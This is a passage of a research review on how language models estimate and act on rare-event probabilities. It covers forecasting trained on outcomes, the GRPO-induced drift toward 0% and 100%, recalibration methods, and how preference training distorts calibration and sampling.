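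Guiomar and colleagues also estimated whether each player gave more weight to early or recent evidence. Some of the weaker models favored early evidence and others favored recent evidence, so recency bias is not a general property of language models. Longer reasoning usually brought these models closer to weighting the two equally. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found traces of both biases inside a model playing a repeated game. The opponent's first and last moves were the easiest to read from the model's internal activity, and the middle ones were the hardest.

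Horowitz and Plonsky expected that further training on tasks like theirs would make models choose more like people. But Centaur, a family of models trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, did little better than guessing in the button game and relied heavily on recent evidence.

Models also sample too narrowly in more realistic work. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had five leading models plan experiments in rounds, such as choosing which protein variants to test next. Exploration came up in 92% of the reasoning models' written reasoning, yet these models mostly proposed experiments close to ones already in the conversation. Removing the earlier results from the prompt restored exploration.

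The researchers tracked the models' beliefs by having another model read their reasoning and estimate how promising they considered each ingredient of an experiment. If someone updates correctly, their current estimate doesn't predict whether the next revision will be up or down. The models' high estimates tended to fall and their low ones to rise, so earlier results had moved them too far. The models overreacted in their stated beliefs as well as their choices, whereas Horowitz and Plonsky measured only choices.

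Letting models think before they choose may help them explore in simple settings. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that it made models as willing as people to try an option to learn about it when the payoffs stayed the same. When the payoffs changed over time, the models still explored less effectively than people.

### When the last outcome deserves attention

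Following the last outcome can be sensible if the world may have changed. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the correct answers sometimes switched without warning. After a single error, people were right more than 90% of the time on the next question and models about 80%. Horowitz and Plonsky's odds never changed, but nobody told the participants this. The possibility of a change could justify a model giving more weight to recent rounds, though not ignoring all the others.

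Nobody seems to have repeated Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment with 2026 models. The nearest test, Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026), covers 11 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model had to choose between two software tools for a routine job. It could read a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool, in which the better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

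The models then learned that the better tool had failed in the previous run. A player who switched after every loss would have picked the worse tool, but the models did so only 0.4% of the time. The log gave them totals and they could reason before answering, so their task was easier than that of Horowitz and Plonsky's models. Even so, the result suggests that current models don't just react to the last outcome when they have a good record to consult.

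The failure had more influence when the models also read advice based on it. Nakayashiki first had each model read an account of the failed run and write advice for future runs, using a published instruction to explain why the run failed. In a new conversation with that advice and the same log, the models picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The advice had almost no effect if the previous run had succeeded.

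Some of this switching may be reasonable, because a recent failure could mean that a tool has broken. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points when the log included a note that failures were independent, and 18 when it didn't. Even the smaller effect is an error, because the lesson gave the model no new evidence.

Lessons like these let one conversation influence the next without any training. They also turn an experience into a description, and a later conversation may contain the advice without any record of how often the tool usually works. The models picked the worse tool less often, only 3.1% of the time, when the instruction no longer implied that something had gone wrong and allowed them to say that nothing needed to change.

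## Training a model on how forecast events turned out

Unlike feedback within a conversation, training on outcomes changes a model's parameters. It could correct errors the model picked up from text, because the reward depends on how often events happen, regardless of how often people write about them.

### From a question to an update

In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained a model on questions such as whether an index of supply-chain disruption for furniture, which stood at 0.53 in October 2025, would rise by more than 0.35 in the next month. They call such a rise a shock.

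The model reads the question and news from before the forecast date, reasons about them and outputs a probability. It usually does this several times, and the probabilities differ because its answers are partly random. The developer then looks up whether the shock happened and rewards each answer using a proper score. A training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that question. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, along with the reasoning that led to them.

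Developers mostly use events that have already been settled, rather than waiting for new outcomes. They choose events settled too recently for the model to have read about the outcomes in pretraining, and they hide any later news from it.

Suppose the model gives four answers to the furniture question and the developer scores them with the Brier score. The table shows how far each answer's reward is above or below the average of the four.

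| Stated probability | If there is no shock | If there is a shock | On average, if the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.051 | −0.224 | +0.023 |
| 10% | +0.043 | −0.132 | +0.026 |
| 20% | +0.013 | +0.038 | +0.016 |
| 40% | −0.107 | +0.318 | −0.064 |

One month's outcome can't show that 10% was the right forecast. A forecast of 5% earns a higher reward than 10% if there is no shock, and so does 40% if there is one. But over many questions where the chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% earns the highest average reward, because each of the few shocks affects the reward much more than an uneventful month does.

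If all four answers are 1%, they get the same reward, so the algorithm has no reason to reinforce one over another, even if a disaster follows. A model that never writes 0.1% therefore can't learn directly that 0.1% would have scored better, although training on other questions may move it toward that answer.

### The main experiments

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The prompts included news headlines, and the reward was the negative Brier score. In a second round they added 100,000 computer-generated questions. They trained on the questions in chronological order, and used each only once because the model started to memorise the outcomes on a second pass.

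On 1,265 later questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for o1, a much larger OpenAI model. Polymarket's prices did better than all three, at 0.151. The trained model's score comes from combining seven forecasts per question, which may explain some of the improvement.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score as the reward. They trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles, then tested it on 500 similar questions and 293 written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. Before training, the model's average log score was about −0.72 on both sets, slightly worse than the −0.69 from always answering 50%. Training raised it to −0.60 and −0.57. The trained model also beat a model from the same family that had seven times as many parameters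 but had not received this training.

Two further studies covered narrower subjects. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B with a Brier reward on 5,609 questions about risks that American companies had disclosed to regulators. The supply-chain study used a log-score reward and 4,972 questions to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters.

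The table shows each model before and after training. Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and how often the events happened, after sorting the forecasts into groups (usually ten). An error of 0.05 means a gap of 5 percentage points. Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable.

| Test questions | Number | Share that happened | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
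| Polymarket | 1,265 | not reported | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| News events | 500 | not reported | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |
| Metaculus | 293 | not reported | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Company risks | 500 | 33.8% | 0.238 → 0.198 | 0.142 → 0.029 |
| Supply-chain shocks | 452 | 10.4% | 0.143 → 0.079 | 0.174 → 0.053 |

Most of the researchers behind these studies work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that develops this kind of training, but other groups have found similar gains. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. That was slightly better than the best general models in the comparison,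 which date from 2025.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on events that hadn't happened yet. Each evening, the models searched the web and forecast 500 events due to be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. A day later, the system looked up the outcomes, calculated Brier rewards and updated the models' parameters. After eight days, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration had improved. But on average the system couldn't find an outcome for about 36% of the questions, and it dropped them from training.

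### How many of these events were rare

Few of these events were rare. About a third of the company "risks" came true, and some were hardly dangers, such as a company announcing that it would buy back its own shares. In the Metaculus tournament before the one Mantic used, 18.8% of comparable questions resolved "yes". The supply-chain shocks come closest to the 10% threshold, but the test included only about 47 of them.

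The untrained model must have overestimated some of the risks. Its calibration error was 17.4 percentage points, although shocks happened only 10.4% of the time. A forecaster who was too low on every question could be off by at most 10.4 points on average, which would happen if it always answered 0%. At least 7 of the 17.4 points must therefore have come from forecasts that were too high. By the same argument, GPT-5, with an error of 13.0 points, also overestimated some of the risks.

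Training corrected much of this, and it did more than lower every forecast. Of the 46 questions the trained model rated most likely to end in a shock, 16 did, compared with 6 of the untrained model's top 46. The trained model also mentioned a base rate, meaning how often such shocks usually happen, in 50% of its answers, up from 9% before training. Another language model counted these mentions, so both percentages are approximate.

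None of these studies reports separate results for events with a probability below 5% or 1%, and it isn't clear that anyone else has published such results for a language model. We can't infer from the good overall figures how well the models forecast events this rare.

### What average calibration leaves out

A forecaster who answered 14.9%, the rate of shocks in the training data, to every supply-chain question would have looked well calibrated. Shocks occurred in 10.4% of the questions, so the forecaster's error would have been 4.5 points, smaller than the trained model's 5.3. The trained model's better Brier score (0.079, compared with 0.095 for the constant forecast) shows that it could tell the questions apart.

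Errors can also cancel out within a group. For example, a model might answer 5% to 1,000 questions, half with a true probability of 0.1% and half with a true probability of 9.9%. It would look perfectly calibrated because about 5% of the events would happen, even though it overestimated the first half of the risks fiftyfold.

Finer groups would contain too few events. If an event has a 0.1% chance of happening in each of 1,000 independent cases, there is a 37% chance that it never happens. Seeing no events would be strong evidence against a forecast of 1%, which implies about ten, but it couldn't distinguish 0.1% from 0.01% or from zero. None of the test sets in the table has anywhere near 1,000 such cases.

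The scores themselves have a related problem. The table shows how much a wrong forecast adds to the expected penalty.

| True probability | Stated probability | Added Brier penalty | Added log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.023 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |

With a Brier reward, moving one forecast from 30% to the correct 40% raises the expected reward as much as correcting 123 forecasts that put a 0.1% risk at 1%. With a log reward, it raises the expected reward only as much as correcting about three of those forecasts. Training with the Brier score therefore gives a model very little extra reward for getting small probabilities right.

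A dangerous forecast can get a better Brier score than a reasonable one. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a 10% chance. A forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than one of 25%, although most people would consider 25% a fair attempt and 0% a failure. In general, a forecast of 0% has a better expected score than any forecast that is more than twice the true probability, so if the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 0% scores better than one of 0.3%.

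This seems to favour the log score for training on rare events, but that score also has drawbacks. Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score, possibly because its penalty can never exceed 1, whereas the log penalty for a single surprise can be enormous. To avoid infinite penalties, *Future-as-Label* treated any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%. Its model therefore earned the same reward for a forecast of 0% as for 0.1%, so the reward did not train it to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

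Weather forecasters have had the same problem. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models were poorly calibrated for extreme wind speeds. Changing the training objective to emphasise extremes helped, but it made forecasts of ordinary winds less well calibrated.

### Drift towards 0% and 100%

Training on outcomes sometimes makes forecasts far too extreme. In the 2025 Polymarket experiment, 39.3% of the forecasts from one version of the model were below 10% or above 90%, and many of these were exactly 0% or 100%. For a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's reasoning described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero", and its forecast was 0.000.

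The cause seems to be one step in a popular training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). After subtracting the average reward for a question, the standard version divides the result by the standard deviation of that question's rewards, a measure of their spread. Dividing puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, which can be useful in mathematics, but in forecasting it makes the model learn less from a rare event.

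In the furniture question, the rewards for the four answers have a standard deviation of 0.063 if there is no shock and 0.206 if there is one, because a shock separates good answers from bad ones more sharply. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks a shock's effect on training more than three times as much as a quiet month's. If the true chance of a shock is 10%, the average push after this division is +0.61 towards the 5% answer and +0.55 towards the correct 10% answer. The imbalance grows as the model's answers fall, so they keep falling.

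Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, demonstrated this in a simulation with known true probabilities. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories and drew each category's true rate at random between 0 and 1. A very simple model learned which whole percentage, from 1% to 99%, to state for each category. With standard GRPO, it ended up at 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and at 99% for every category above 50%. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

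They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, and found the same thing. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The two versions picked the more likely outcome almost equally often, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

People make a similar error when they sample by switching back and forth between options and then favour whichever won more rounds. For a rare event, the lower of two forecasts scores better on most questions, and the division reduces the weight of its occasional heavy losses. But developers can avoid the error, because it comes from one algorithm's arithmetic. When Turtel and colleagues left out the division in the Polymarket experiment, only 7.9% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%. Mantic and *Future-as-Label* also left it out.

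Too much training on the same questions can have this effect even without the division. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can come to predict 0% or 100% because it has learned individual outcomes instead of how to weigh evidence. They suggest stopping the training early, among other safeguards.

### Recalibration after training

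Correcting a model's answers with a formula can also improve its probabilities, and takes less computation than training the model. In Platt scaling, the forecaster converts the probability to log odds, multiplies by a constant and converts the result back to a probability. A constant above 1 moves every forecast away from 50%.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) recommends Platt scaling for a system built on models that were not trained on forecast outcomes. Their forecasts tended to stay too close to 50%. Even for an event that was certain, the models often answered 95% and explained that something unexpected might happen. Platt scaling with a constant of √3 (about 1.73) improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on 498 questions.

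The improvement came mostly from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. The same formula does something much more drastic to small probabilities:

| Original forecast | After scaling by √3 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 0.61% |
| 1% | 0.035% |
| 0.1% | 0.0006% |

One of the benchmark's questions was whether a disaster costing over $1 billion would be widely blamed on an AI cyberattack before 2025. If a model had put the chance at 1 in 100, the correction would have lowered it to about 1 in 2,900. When such an event doesn't happen, the change improves the Brier score by only 0.0001, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether the lower figure is better.

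The correction doesn't always help with ordinary forecasts either. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same constant to a different set of forecasts, and the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

Another method, isotonic regression, estimates the correction from past outcomes. It sorts past forecasts from lowest to highest and replaces each with the observed frequency of events among similar forecasts, without reversing the order. If events happened 12% of the time when the model said 20%, a new forecast of 20% becomes 12%. For rare events, the small-sample problem returns. If the 300 lowest forecasts all concern risks of 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that none of the events has happened, in which case the method changes those forecasts to exactly 0%.

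Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, directly compared recalibration with outcome training. They tested the trained *Future-as-Label* model and the untrained Qwen3-32B on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and 3,208 from Kalshi, another prediction market.

| Forecasts | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | Brier score, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.158 | 0.238 |
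| Untrained model with Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.251 |
| Untrained model with isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| Outcome-trained model | 0.137 | 0.258 |

On the first set, isotonic regression did as well as outcome training with a tiny fraction of the computation. On Kalshi, neither remedy worked, and the outcome-trained model did worse than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. Dai and colleagues had fitted the corrections to questions from the first two sites. Both remedies may have failed because events happened less often on those sites than on Kalshi, so the corrections, and perhaps the training too, lowered forecasts by the wrong amount for Kalshi.

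A small language model worked better as a correction. It read the question as well as the forecast, and had been trained on both outcomes and human forecasts. It lowered the untrained model's score on Kalshi to 0.228. Because it reads the question, it can adjust a 1% forecast for a common illness differently from a 1% forecast for a nuclear accident, which Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't do.

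### Do untrained models avoid very low forecasts?

Recalibration should raise or lower small forecasts depending on the model's initial error. If untrained models rarely give forecasts below 5%, as *AIA Forecaster* suggests, they will overestimate most rare events. The overestimates in the supply-chain study are consistent with this.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Dai and colleagues found that the untrained models they tested were overconfident, meaning their forecasts were too extreme. Jhang's experiment with everyday statements also found that models often answer at the very ends of the scale. The studies used different models and questions, and *AIA Forecaster* averaged several forecasts, which by itself pulls results away from 0% and 100%. A model can also show both patterns, answering 0% to whatever seems impossible and 5% to whatever seems merely unlikely, with little in between.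 We would need to know how often models state probabilities between 0.01% and 1%, but no study described here counted this.

### Would outcome training produce the human pattern?

Training on outcomes rewards a model based on the probabilities it states, so it could make the model underestimate rare events. Any underweighting of those events in the model's choices would be an indirect effect.

The best reason to expect underestimation is that the training data contain so few disasters. If 500 of the questions each concern a disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening, there is a 61% chance that none of those disasters happens. The questions also tend to come from short periods. The *Future-as-Label* training set covers seven months, and FutureWorld's training lasted eight days. The supply-chain researchers left out everything before 2022 to avoid the disruption of the COVID-19 pandemic. That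 makes sense for a study of normal conditions, but it removed the one great disaster in recent supply-chain history from the training data. A survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, lists calibration under changed conditions among the problems for future work.

Dropping unresolved questions could make this worse. FutureWorld excludes events that are postponed or cancelled, or whose results are late, and a disaster can cause any of these.

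The order of training might also matter, because some developers don't shuffle the cases. The Polymarket model was trained on its questions in chronological order, and FutureWorld's models learn from each day's events in turn, so their last updates come from the most recent events. A final month without disasters might therefore lower their estimates, and a recent disaster might raise them. Recent outcomes influence people in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in these models.

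However, a proper score rewards forecasts that match the long-run average, and the training algorithm uses every outcome in the data instead of a remembered few. It also gives rare outcomes the right weight, provided the developer leaves out the division that causes drift. With a Brier reward, one occurrence of an event favours an answer of 1% over 0.1% about as strongly as 181 non-occurrences favour 0.1% over 1%.

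A model can also pool what it learns across similar questions. The supply-chain training data covered 25 countries and 88 products and included about 740 shocks, so the model could learn how often shocks happen in general even if some products never had one. Its greater use of base rates suggests that it did. Training on events that mostly didn't happen can raise an estimate as well as lower it. In an example the researchers published, the model estimated a 20% chance of a shock before training. After training, it calculated a 16% chance under one assumption and 35% under another, and settled on 30%.

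The case that models underestimate rare events is weaker for events like these, which are uncommon but appear in the data hundreds of times, than for disasters that are much rarer or that all depend on one cause. This is because training rewards the model for giving such disasters a lower probability in every year without one.

Market prices could supply some of the missing information. Lee and colleagues argue that prices make better training targets than outcomes when there are few similar events, and worse ones when there are many. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1% and the market price is always 2%. The average of the outcomes becomes more accurate than the price only after about 100 similar questions. A model can also learn from a 2% price that the event is possible, which it can't learn from a run of non-events. But a model trained only on prices would also learn the market's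 errors.

A simulation could settle much of this. Bereket and Leskovec's 20 categories had random rates, so only about two would have been below 10%, and their model couldn't output a probability under 1%. Researchers could repeat the experiment with true rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, using a language model that can output probabilities of any size. They could then offer the trained model gambles on the same events. If it gave the right probabilities but chose as if the rare events would never happen, it would be underweighting them as people do.

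## Training a model on comparisons and preferences

Training on outcomes requires a record of what happened, and for rare disasters that record is short. Comparisons are easier to collect, because a judge only has to pick the better of two answers, as in preference training. But a judge who picks one outcome over another doesn't say how often either happens, so it isn't obvious that a model can learn probabilities this way.

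Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, tested this under favourable conditions. Their model gave accurate probabilities before training on comparisons, and their judge knew what had happened and always told the truth. The training still made the probabilities much less accurate.

### A simulated robot push

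In the simulation, a robot arm pushes a 4 cm cube towards a target, past an object it should not touch. Outcomes differ in where the cube ends up (on the target, elsewhere on the table or off the table), whether the object is touched, and whether the cube drops. This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 outcomes, and the nine with a drop or contact count as hazards.

The result depends on friction, the delay in the arm's response and a small error in the measured gap. The model reads a description of the layout and the push, but is never given these three values. For each situation, the researchers ran all 80 combinations of four friction levels, four delays and five errors. A hazard that occurred in 16 of the 80 runs had a true probability of 20%.

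Shi and colleagues first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on these probabilities. On new layouts, its estimates of the chance of a hazard were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. They then trained it further on comparisons. For each comparison, a computer picked one of the 80 cases at random, and an automatic judge chose whichever of two descriptions was closer to the result. An error about the cube's final position or about a drop counted once against a description, and an error about contact counted twice.

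The table shows how much probability the model gave to outcomes that didn't occur in any of the 80 cases, after 64 comparisons or observed outcomes per situation. Where there are two figures, they come from two runs.

| Further training | Probability on outcomes that never occurred |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Comparisons, with the usual Bradley–Terry method | 39.0%, 43.1% |
| The same comparisons, with a method that knew the judge's rule | 0.5%, 0.6% |
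| Outcomes themselves | 0.4% |

More comparisons didn't fix the Bradley–Terry method, which misplaced 33% of the probability after 16 comparisons per situation and between 38% and 43% after 64 to 1,024. Before the training, the researchers had calculated that it would misplace about 38%. The other methods never misplaced more than 1.4%.

The model's most likely outcome was still the right one about 94% of the time, almost as often as before.

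### How an outcome that never happens wins comparisons

The Bradley–Terry method dates from 1952 and turns paired comparisons into scores. It assumes that if two options have scores b₁ and b₂, the first wins with probability

b₁ / (b₁ + b₂)

Shi and colleagues used the model's probability for each outcome as that outcome's score, and trained the model to predict the judge's picks. To see why this goes wrong, suppose the possible outcomes are "safe", "near miss" and "accident", in that order along a line, with true probabilities of 90%, 0% and 10%. The judge sees each pair equally often and picks the outcome closer to what happened.

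| Pair | Winner when all is safe (90%) | Winner after an accident (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or near miss | Safe | Near miss |
| Safe or accident | Safe | Accident |
| Near miss or accident | Near miss | Accident |

A near miss wins half of its comparisons even though it never happens. It beats "safe" in the 10% of cases that end in an accident, because it is closer to an accident than "safe" is, and it beats "accident" in the 90% of cases that end safely, because it is closer to safety.

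Call the three scores s, n and a. When the method fits the picks as well as it can, each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For the near miss, this means

n/(n + s) + n/(n + a) = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1

which is true only if s/n = n/a. If we call that ratio r, the same condition for "safe" is

r/(r + 1) + r²/(r² + 1) = 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8

and r comes to about 5.12. The scores are therefore in the proportion 5.12 to 1 to 0.195. Dividing each by their total of 6.32 gives 81% for safe, 16% for a near miss and 3% for an accident.

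So the training invents near misses and also makes the accident look less than a third as likely as it is. The underestimate gets worse in proportion as accidents become rarer:

| True probability of an accident | Fitted: safe | Fitted: near miss | Fitted: accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| 1% | 98% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |

In the last row, the accident's probability is about 250 times too low. Shi and colleagues did not test whether comparisons can cause underestimation, but their formula implies that they do here. Their model usually overestimated hazards instead, because much of the misplaced probability fell on outcomes that counted as hazards. In one situation with a 20% chance of a hazard, it gave 36.7%. Our example would also show overestimation if we counted near misses as hazards, since the total would rise from 10% to 19%.

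The problem comes from asking the judge to choose between two wrong descriptions. If only two outcomes are possible, one description is always right, and the method recovers the true probabilities. It would also recover them in the example if the judge called a tie whenever neither description was right, because ties don't affect the training. But with 12 outcomes and randomly chosen pairs, five out of six comparisons would then be ties.

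Knowing the judge's rule also solves the problem. Under that rule, "near miss" beats "safe" only after a near miss or an accident, and "accident" beats "near miss" only after an accident, which happens 10% of the time. Since "safe" beats "near miss" 90% of the time, the probability of a near miss must be zero. Shi and colleagues gave this method the exact rule, which a developer wouldn't have for human judges.

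### What the errors cost

To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers had the robot push only if the model's estimated chance of a hazard was 23% or less, a cutoff they had chosen for the original model. Reaching the target scored 1, a hazard scored −3 and not pushing scored 0.

After the Bradley–Terry training, the robot wrongly refused to push in about 13% of situations, up from 1.7%. It never pushed when it should have refused, whereas the original model did so 3.7% of the time. The average value of a decision was 0.103, compared with 0.134 for the model trained on the same comparisons using the judge's rule. In new situations the difference was smaller, between 0.013 and 0.018.

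Raising the cutoff to between 42% and 46% removed the loss, because the model still ranked the situations by risk reasonably well. But choosing the new cutoff required knowing the true probabilities, and comparisons are most useful when a developer doesn't know them.

The loss also depended on four physically impossible outcomes, in which the cube drops below the tabletop yet ends up on the table. All four count as hazards. When the researchers removed them and repeated the training, about 29 percentage points of probability still moved to outcomes that never occurred, but the average loss fell to 0.006 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

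Too much caution can help when mistakes carry a large penalty. When the penalty for a hazard was 9 instead of 3, the Bradley–Terry model made better decisions than the one trained with the judge's rule, although both did worse than the original. This advantage wasn't consistent when 1,024 comparisons were used.

Applying these numbers to chatbots would be a mistake, because the experiment covered only one simulated task, one small model and one judge, and the researchers needed to know the true probabilities to measure the errors. "Never occurred" also refers only to the 80 cases, and using a finer set of 252 cases lowered the misplaced probability somewhat, to between 34% and 37%. The calculation behind the error applies more generally, because it depends only on the outcomes, the pairs and the judge.

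### From robot pushes to chatbots

People who judge a chatbot's answers usually don't know what will happen, so training a model on their preferences could teach it to overestimate rare risks as they do.

Developers also limit how far preference training can move a model from its starting point. One common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In theory, its final probabilities are proportional to

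starting probability × score^(1/β)

where the score is the Bradley–Terry score and a smaller β allows more movement. Shi and colleagues' training corresponds to β = 1 with equal starting probabilities for every outcome. If we use the true probabilities from the accident example as the starting point instead, the near miss stays near zero, but the accident falls from 10% to about 0.4%. Starting from an accurate model would therefore prevent the invented near misses and make the underestimate worse. The researchers did not test this version.

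According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes preference training greatly exaggerate the majority's view. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often and 60% of judges prefer the first, so the scores are in the ratio 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, the final probabilities are in the ratio 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives the first answer 98% of the time. Its confidence in that answer reflects the judges' preference and the choice of β, and is little evidence of whether the answer is right.

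### Confidence after training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 became the standard evidence that training after pretraining can harm calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report to show that calibration gets worse even when accuracy improves. It also attributes the problem to tests that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, because a model then loses nothing by guessing.

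*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 22,267 factual questions. Mistral-Nemo-12B's calibration error rose from 0.017 after pretraining to 0.264 in the finished chatbot, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.018 to 0.262. The finished models often gave invented answers a probability of at least 95%. But these models went through several kinds of training after pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from preference training.

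In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data with three different methods to separate the methods' effects. They then compared each copy's confidence in its answers with how often it was right.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
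| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| Rewards | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that preference and reward training cause overconfidence, while imitation, which uses the log score, encourages calibration. Their results support the claim about imitation better than the claim about overconfidence. Calibration improved under all three methods, though they attribute the improvement under DPO and reward training to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been through reward training, so the experiment mainly shows that imitation can correct a model's confidence afterward. The best evidence of harm from DPO is in the last column, which shows that the model became slightly worse at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

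This evidence concerns a model's confidence that an answer is correct, not the risks it states. No study described here compares the small probabilities a model states just before and just after preference training, though researchers could make that comparison with the Olmo models.

### Rare outcomes that models describe but never produce

Later training may also remove rare outcomes from what a model produces without changing the odds it states. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to pick one of five options at random, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. In 200 separate attempts, it picked the first option essentially every time and never picked the last. Correct sampling would miss the 5% option in all 200 attempts only about once in 28,500 experiments. Yet when asked for the whole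 distribution in a single answer, the model described distributions like this one almost perfectly.

If someone used this model to simulate 200 patients, one at a time, each with a 5% risk of a complication, it might give the most likely answer every time and produce no complications at all. Answering this way maximizes how often the model is right, but it doesn't follow an instruction to pick at random. The result would look like complete neglect of a rare event, but the model would not have underestimated the risk or underweighted it in a choice between gambles.

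To see where this problem comes from, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2 after each stage of training. The share of its picks that would have to change to match the target was 24% after pretraining, 32% after imitation training, 41% after preference training and 44% after training with rewards. Preference training therefore accounted for a little under half of the increase. Other causes are possible, because a Mistral model whose developer describes only imitation training had a similar problem.

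The problem also seems avoidable. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that ordinary instruction-trained models matched target distributions worse than pretrained ones on every task. The paper's training method, designed to preserve a range of answers, matched or beat the pretrained models in 20 of 21 comparisons.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that pretrained models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison. If post-training gave models human distortions, we would expect the opposite. The result covers human behaviour in general, so it is only indirect evidence about rare events.

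### Effects on risk-taking

The Olmo 3 results in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* showed no systematic effect of preference training on how a model weights stated odds. They are the most direct evidence on this question, as other studies measure willingness to take risks more generally.

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared pretrained and finished versions of two small models on a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, where a score of 23 to 28 counts as average. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 27.8 to 25.6, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 26.9 to 22.7. The finished models were slightly more cautious, but two pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

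The models also chose between thousands of pairs of gambles, and the researchers looked for a formula to predict their choices. The best formula predicted 70% of the pretrained Llama's choices and 94% of the finished version's, compared with 75% and 83% for Qwen. Later training seems to have made both models more consistent. The researchers also report that these formulas fit models trained with human feedback badly. However, that group appears to include a mathematics model and a reasoning model, so this result is poor evidence about preference training.

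In a second, more informative experiment, Wang, Li and Chen invented decision-makers with attitudes to risk ranging from very cautious to risk-seeking, and used DPO to train models on the choices each one made. The trained models agreed with the intended decision-maker on 85% to 98% of new gambles. DPO did better than imitation in 32 of 36 comparisons. Preference training can therefore make a model bolder or more cautious, depending on which choices the developer rewards.

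The training may have changed the models' beliefs as well as their choices. On a separate questionnaire, the model trained to seek risk was the most willing to take financial risks, and it also rated risky activities as less dangerous. The effect was weaker outside finance. None of the training gambles involved a rare event, since the chance of the larger payoff was always between 20% and 80%.

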